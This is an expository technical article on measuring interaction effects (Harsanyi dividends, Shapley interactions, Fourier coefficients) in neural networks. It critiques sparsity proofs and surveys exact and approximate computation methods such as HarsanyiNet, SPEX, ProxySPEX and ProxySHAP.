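In their 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues tried to prove that trained networks must have sparse effects. Write ū(m) for the average output over all masked inputs with exactly m variables present. They assume three things:

- Sets above a certain size have no effect.
- ū(m) never falls as m increases. This is the monotonicity condition.
- Masking doesn't reduce the average output too steeply: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m, for some constant p. With p = 1, masking half of the variables must leave at least half of the average output. In their experiments p was about 0.9 to 1.5.

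From these assumptions they derive a limit on A(k), the sum of the effects of all sets with k members. To limit the number of salient effects as well, they need to know how much the positive and negative effects cancel. Let η(k) be |A(k)| divided by the sum of the absolute values of these effects. If every salient effect has an absolute value of at least τ, then at most |A(k)| / (τ · η(k)) sets with k members have salient effects.

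They tested this on 1,000 sentences with ten words selected from each, so there were 1,024 possible effects:

| Language model | Sentences that met monotonicity | Average salient effects | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The networks were much sparser than the theorem requires. Even the sentences that failed monotonicity had only about 43 to 80 salient effects on average. The first condition restricted very little here, because Ren and colleagues set the maximum size of an effect at nine words, which ruled out only the effect of all ten words together.

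Cancellation is the weak point of the proof. The second and third conditions concern only averages over all sets of the same size, so a dense network whose effects cancel can meet them as well as a sparse one. If we take any network with ten variables, add 1 to the effects of 60 of the 120 possible triples, and subtract 1 from the other 60, every average ū(m) stays the same. The new network therefore meets those two conditions as well as the old one did, but it may now have 120 strong triples. The bound allows for this only because η(3) becomes smaller. Measuring η(k) requires the whole list of effects, and we can count the strong ones directly from that list.

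Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two in 2026. They keep monotonicity and add smoothness, which says that the average gain from one more variable can't change abruptly:

|ū(k + 2) − 2ū(k + 1) + ū(k)| ≤ C/n

Their bound for AND and OR effects together is M/(ηε), where ε is the tolerance, η again measures cancellation, and M is the smallest total of the size-by-size sums that can match the averages. They found that η averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, and was above 0.1 for 96.6% and 86.9% of inputs respectively. Cancellation therefore seems moderate in most cases, but this is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the two conditions.

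Their figures for M don't come from real networks either. They generated 10,000 random sequences of averages that met the conditions and reported the 95th percentile of M, so M is higher for one sequence in twenty. Real networks needn't resemble a random sample of such sequences. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.376, the bound on the number of effects is also about 133 times M.

Some functions do not have sparse interactions. Suppose the output is +1 when an odd number of variables is present and −1 when the number is even. The dividend of a set of s variables is then 2^s for odd s and −2^s for even s. With ten variables, all 1,023 non-empty sets have nonzero dividends, and the largest has a magnitude of 1,024, although the output is always +1 or −1. This parity function violates monotonicity. Random noise violates the limit on set size because it gives nearly every set a nonzero dividend. Ren and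 colleagues suggest removing small amounts of noise before computing the dividends, but they accept that the interactions may not be sparse for a task like parity.

### Strong interactions in large contexts

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, by Deng, Ren and colleagues (December 2025), seems to contradict the finding that large sets have weak effects. They report that pairs of variables interact strongly when almost none or almost all of the other variables are present, and much more weakly in between. They found this U-shaped pattern in image, language, point-cloud and tabular networks, and it appeared early in training.

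The conflict comes from two uses of the word "order". Deng and colleagues use it for context size, the number of other variables present when they measure a pair's joint effect. The papers on sparsity use it for set size. In a large context, a pair's joint effect includes the dividends of many small sets, so it can be strong even if every large set has a dividend of zero.

For example, suppose that among ten variables the pair {i, j} has a dividend of −2, each of the eight triples containing it has a dividend of 0.5, and no larger set has any effect. With m other variables present, the pair's joint effect is −2 + 0.5m, which is −2 when m = 0, zero when m = 4, and +2 when m = 8. The strength of the interaction is therefore U-shaped in m, even though no effect involves more than three variables.

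Averaging may also contribute to the dip in the middle. Deng and colleagues average a pair's joint effect over all contexts of one size before they take its absolute value. With ten variables, there is one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but 70 of size 4, so positive and negative effects have more chance to cancel there. Their proof that medium-sized contexts are harder to learn similarly assumes that the relevant gradients average to zero. The learning signal then shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts, as the average of many independent random numbers does. A pair could therefore interact strongly in many medium-sized contexts and still have a weak average.

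## What it costs to compute the interactions

To compute every dividend exactly, we need the network's output on all 2^n masked inputs, so each extra variable doubles the number of runs. The arithmetic that follows takes less compute. We start with a table of these outputs and take the variables one at a time. For each set containing the variable, we subtract the current entry for the same set without it. In the earlier three-variable game, the entry for 123 goes from 11 to 10, then to 9, and then to 6, which is its dividend. This takes n·2^(n−1) subtractions in total, consistent with the order of n·2^n steps given by Kang and colleagues.

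| Variables | Network runs | Subtractions | Unknowns in an AND-OR fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 2,048 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 53,248 | 16,384 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 419,430,400 | 67,108,864 |

At 1,000 runs a second, one image with 25 variables would take more than nine hours, and 1,000 such images would take more than a year.

Fitting both AND and OR effects needs no further runs of the network, but it adds an optimisation to split the network's outputs between the two. In Lou and colleagues' formulation, the AND part and the OR part are each a list of 2^n numbers with its own transform, so an iterative optimiser has to repeat both transforms each time it adjusts the split.

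The group acknowledges this problem in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuning. They write that "extracting interaction effects incurs exponential computational cost" and point to approximate methods, including two from Berkeley.

### Keeping the number of variables small

In their August 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the cost down by using only nine or ten variables per input. For images, this means that fifteen of the 25 blocks stay visible in every masked input, which changes what the effects mean. Let B be the set of these fifteen blocks, and J(S) the dividend that a set S would have if we could mask all 25. The dividend of a non-empty set S of the ten chosen blocks is then

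I(S) = Σ over R ⊆ B of J(S ∪ R)

Each reported effect is therefore the sum of 2^15 = 32,768 effects from the full game. Effects that involve only the fifteen visible blocks disappear, because they are part of the output that the group subtracts to make v(∅) = 0.

If the book always stays in the scene in the study-room function, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, its own effect of 3 disappears. The desk and the lamp get a joint effect of 2, and the result doesn't show that this effect depends on the book. Similarly, an effect that the group assigns to two image blocks may depend on five blocks.

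Grouping words into phrases can also hide effects. In the earlier example of "never fails to impress", adding both negative words to "impress" left the output at +2. If a researcher treats "never fails" as one phrase, its dividend and its joint effect with "impress" are both zero. The phrase then appears to have no effect, although masking only one of its words would reverse the output.

The small number of variables also weakens the tests of the sparsity theorem. To check monotonicity and smoothness on image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues wanted to mask all 25 blocks, but they considered 2^25 runs intractable. They instead joined neighbouring blocks into twelve pairs, with one block left over, for a total of 13 variables. As a result, they checked the conditions on one game and counted the salient effects on another. They could have kept all 25 blocks, because both conditions concern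 only average outputs, which can be estimated from a random sample of masked inputs.

### Estimating averages by sampling

Shapley values and multi-order interactions are also averages, so we can estimate them by sampling. For Shapley values, we sample from the n! orders of the variables. Each order takes n + 1 runs of the network and gives one marginal contribution for every variable. For a multi-order interaction, we draw random contexts of m other variables and run the network four times in each: with both members of the pair, with each one alone, and with neither.

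The error depends on how much the joint effect varies between contexts and how many contexts we sample. If the standard deviation is 1, then 400 contexts, or 1,600 runs, give a typical error of 0.05, whether the input has 20 variables or 2,000. But with 25 variables there are 300 pairs and 24 context sizes, so measuring each pair separately at each size would take 11.5 million runs, about a third as many as the exact calculation.

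Reusing runs for many sets saves evaluations but adds noise. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) analysed an estimator that uses every run for every set. For the Shapley interaction index of a set of k ≥ 2 variables, their bound on the estimator's variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. For single variables, it grows only as log n.

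Sampling works badly for the dividends of large sets, because a dividend is a sum rather than an average. The dividend of ten variables is 1,024 times the average of its signed outputs, so an error of 0.01 in that average becomes an error of about 10 in the dividend. We can compute the dividends of small sets exactly, without running the network on larger sets. Covering all sets of up to three variables out of 25 takes only 2,626 runs. However, each of these runs masks at least 22 of the 25 variables, so they can't show whether larger sets matter.

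### Building the interactions into the network

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, avoided the problem by designing a network whose units compute the dividends directly. Each unit has a set of children, which are input variables in the first layer and units of earlier layers after that. It works in three steps:

1. It takes a weighted sum of its children's values.
2. It multiplies the sum by 1 if all its children are non-zero, and by 0 otherwise.
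3. It replaces a negative result with zero.

Each input to the network is a variable's difference from its baseline, so a masked variable has the value 0. Masking a variable switches off every unit that depends on it, directly or through other units. A unit is therefore active only if all the input variables below it are present, and other variables don't affect it. This makes each unit an all-or-nothing game with a single Harsanyi dividend.

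The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units in all layers. If R_u is the set of input variables below unit u, z_u its value and w_u its weight in the output, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ over units u with i ∈ R_u of w_u·z_u / |R_u|

For the study room, one first-layer unit could detect the book and another could detect the desk and lamp together. A second-layer unit with these two as children would be active only when all three objects are present. If each active unit has the value 1, the output weights are 3 for the book unit, 0 for the desk-and-lamp unit and 2 for the second-layer unit. One run then gives the book 3 + ⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. Training determines the children as well as the weights.

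Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with two versions of ShapNet, an earlier network designed to produce Shapley values. The shallow version allows interactions among only a few variables, four in their tests. The deep version allows interactions among more variables but no longer guarantees exact Shapley values.

| Classification accuracy | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|
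| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% |
| Television news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% |

HarsanyiNet's Shapley values had a root mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷ or less, which is rounding error. Deep ShapNet's errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.89. On the three tabular datasets, DeepSHAP and FastSHAP, two fast approximations that also need only one run, had errors between 0.27 and 1.31. Sampling methods usually needed thousands of runs to get reasonably accurate values. For the images, Chen and colleagues could check the values against the exact formula only for 12 randomly chosen variables at a time, with the rest left unmasked. The proof covers the larger cases.

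HarsanyiNet's main limitation is that it can explain only itself. We can't convert an existing language model into a HarsanyiNet, and one trained on the same data would be a different network with different effects. Its sparsity is also built in. The version for tabular data has 300 units, so it can have at most 300 non-zero effects out of the 4,095 possible for the 12 census variables.

### Searching for the few large effects

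If only K of the 2^n dividends are non-zero, it should be possible to find them with far fewer than 2^n runs. Kang and colleagues proposed the Sparse Möbius Transform for this purpose in the 2024 paper in which they measured sparsity. They borrowed from group testing, which Robert Dorfman devised to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling many blood samples, testing the pool, and looking further only if the result was positive.

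The algorithm chooses a small collection of masked inputs whose outputs give the sum of the dividends in each of several bins. When few dividends are non-zero, many bins contain only one non-zero dividend. To find which set that dividend belongs to, the algorithm masks further variables and measures the bin's sum again. Suppose a bin contains only I(12) = 3. Masking variable 1 or variable 2 reduces the sum to 0, while masking any other variable leaves it at 3, so the set must be {1, 2}. If the bin also contained I(3) = 1, masking variable 1 would reduce the sum from 4 to 1, which shows that the bin contains more than one non-zero dividend. After identifying a dividend, the algorithm subtracts it from the other bins that contain it, which often leaves another non-zero dividend alone in its bin.

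Masking the variables one at a time takes on the order of K·n runs. If every set with a non-zero effect has at most t members, the algorithm can mask variables in groups, and on the order of K·t·log n runs are enough. In simulations with 1,000 variables and 100 non-zero effects, Kang and colleagues recovered every effect from about 100,000 runs. The algorithm saves few runs on short inputs. Their six-word example took 56, compared with 64 for the exact calculation.

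The guarantees hold with high probability for large n and assume that the non-zero sets are scattered at random. The K·n result assumes that all subsets are equally likely, so a typical non-zero set would contain about half the variables, whereas small sets dominate in trained networks. The K·t·log n result is closer to the real case, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words with a strong joint effect as a pair are likely to appear together in larger sets too.

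A more serious problem is noise, including the many small effects that aren't exactly zero. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice because dividends amplify noise. They replaced the dividends with Fourier coefficients:

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ over S ⊆ N of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S)

A Fourier coefficient is an average of signed outputs, so independent errors partly cancel. With ten variables, its typical error is 1/32 of the error in one output, while the dividend of the full set has a typical error 32 times the error in one output. SPEX uses similar bins and subtractions, but identifies each set with an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. With the settings in the paper, it needs about 3,840·log₂ n runs for n variables, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 variables.

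We can convert the coefficients back into dividends with

I(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ over S ⊇ T of F(S)

but the factor of 2^|T| brings back some of the amplification, so the conversion is safest for small sets. Sparsity also means something different here. A single AND effect of ten variables becomes 1,024 equally small Fourier coefficients, while the parity function, which has 1,023 non-zero dividends, needs only one.

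Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, measuring R² on 10,000 random masked inputs per example. This is a fairer test of prediction than the one behind the group's R² of 0.997. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score variables one at a time. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

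They also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, which is available only through its outputs. In an altered trolley problem, the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, but the model still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. They found that the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" jointly pushed the model away from the right answer, perhaps because these words evoked the original puzzle.

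### Fitting trees to the network's outputs

Tens of thousands of runs per input is still a lot of computation for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate explanations. It runs the network on random masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which is much easier than calculating those of the network. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy.

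Trees suit this task if a strong interaction among several variables usually comes with strong interactions among subsets of them. Butler and colleagues took the strongest Fourier coefficients in 20 examples from each of two tasks and removed one variable at a time from each coefficient's set of variables. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the strongest. The Fourier transform creates such a hierarchy by itself, which weakens this evidence. For example, a function whose only effect is an AND of three variables has eight equally strong coefficients, one for each subset, so it would score 100% on this test.

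On four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more accurate than a linear model without interactions. It reduced computing time about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for an image-and-text model. These reductions were smaller than the reduction in runs because fitting the trees also takes time. Butler and colleagues also found that the trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

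ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also uses trees but estimates indices such as the Shapley interaction index. It calculates the index exactly for the trees, and can then use sampling to estimate the index for the trees' errors. Because the index is linear, adding the two results gives an estimate for the network. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 variables, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1) for sets of up to k variables. Otherwise its noise can make the estimate worse.

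Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Thies and colleagues ran the model on every masked input to get the true values only for games with up to 25 variables. For larger tabular games, they explained tree-based models, which allowed an exact calculation but may have favoured a tree-based method, though their tests on other kinds of model make this less of a concern. For CLIP, an image-and-text model with 60 to 72 variables per example, they had no true values, so they judged the explanations by how well they predicted the effect of removing variables.

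### What the faster methods give up

All these search methods need some form of sparsity, and Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without it. But sparsity has been measured exhaustively only for inputs of up to about 20 variables. For an input of 1,000 words, nobody can calculate every effect to see what a search has missed, and exact matching no longer guarantees that the explanation is right on every masked input.

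Testing on random masked inputs is a reasonable substitute, but the test inputs are all far from the original sentence. If each of 400 words has an even chance of staying, about 95% of the test inputs keep between 180 and 220 words. An AND effect of 20 words would appear in only about one test input in a million, so 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss it. An explanation could leave out this effect and still have an R² close to 1, yet be badly wrong about the one input it is meant to explain.

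Kang and colleagues partly address this by starting from the complete input and removing the variables that SPEX identifies as most influential. On long inputs, this changed the output more than removing the variables chosen by single-variable methods. The test shows that SPEX found important variables, but not that it correctly predicted the size of the change. A direct check would compare its predictions with the network's outputs on the complete input and on each input with one variable masked. For 1,000 variables, this would add 1,001 runs to the tens of thousands that SPEX already needs.
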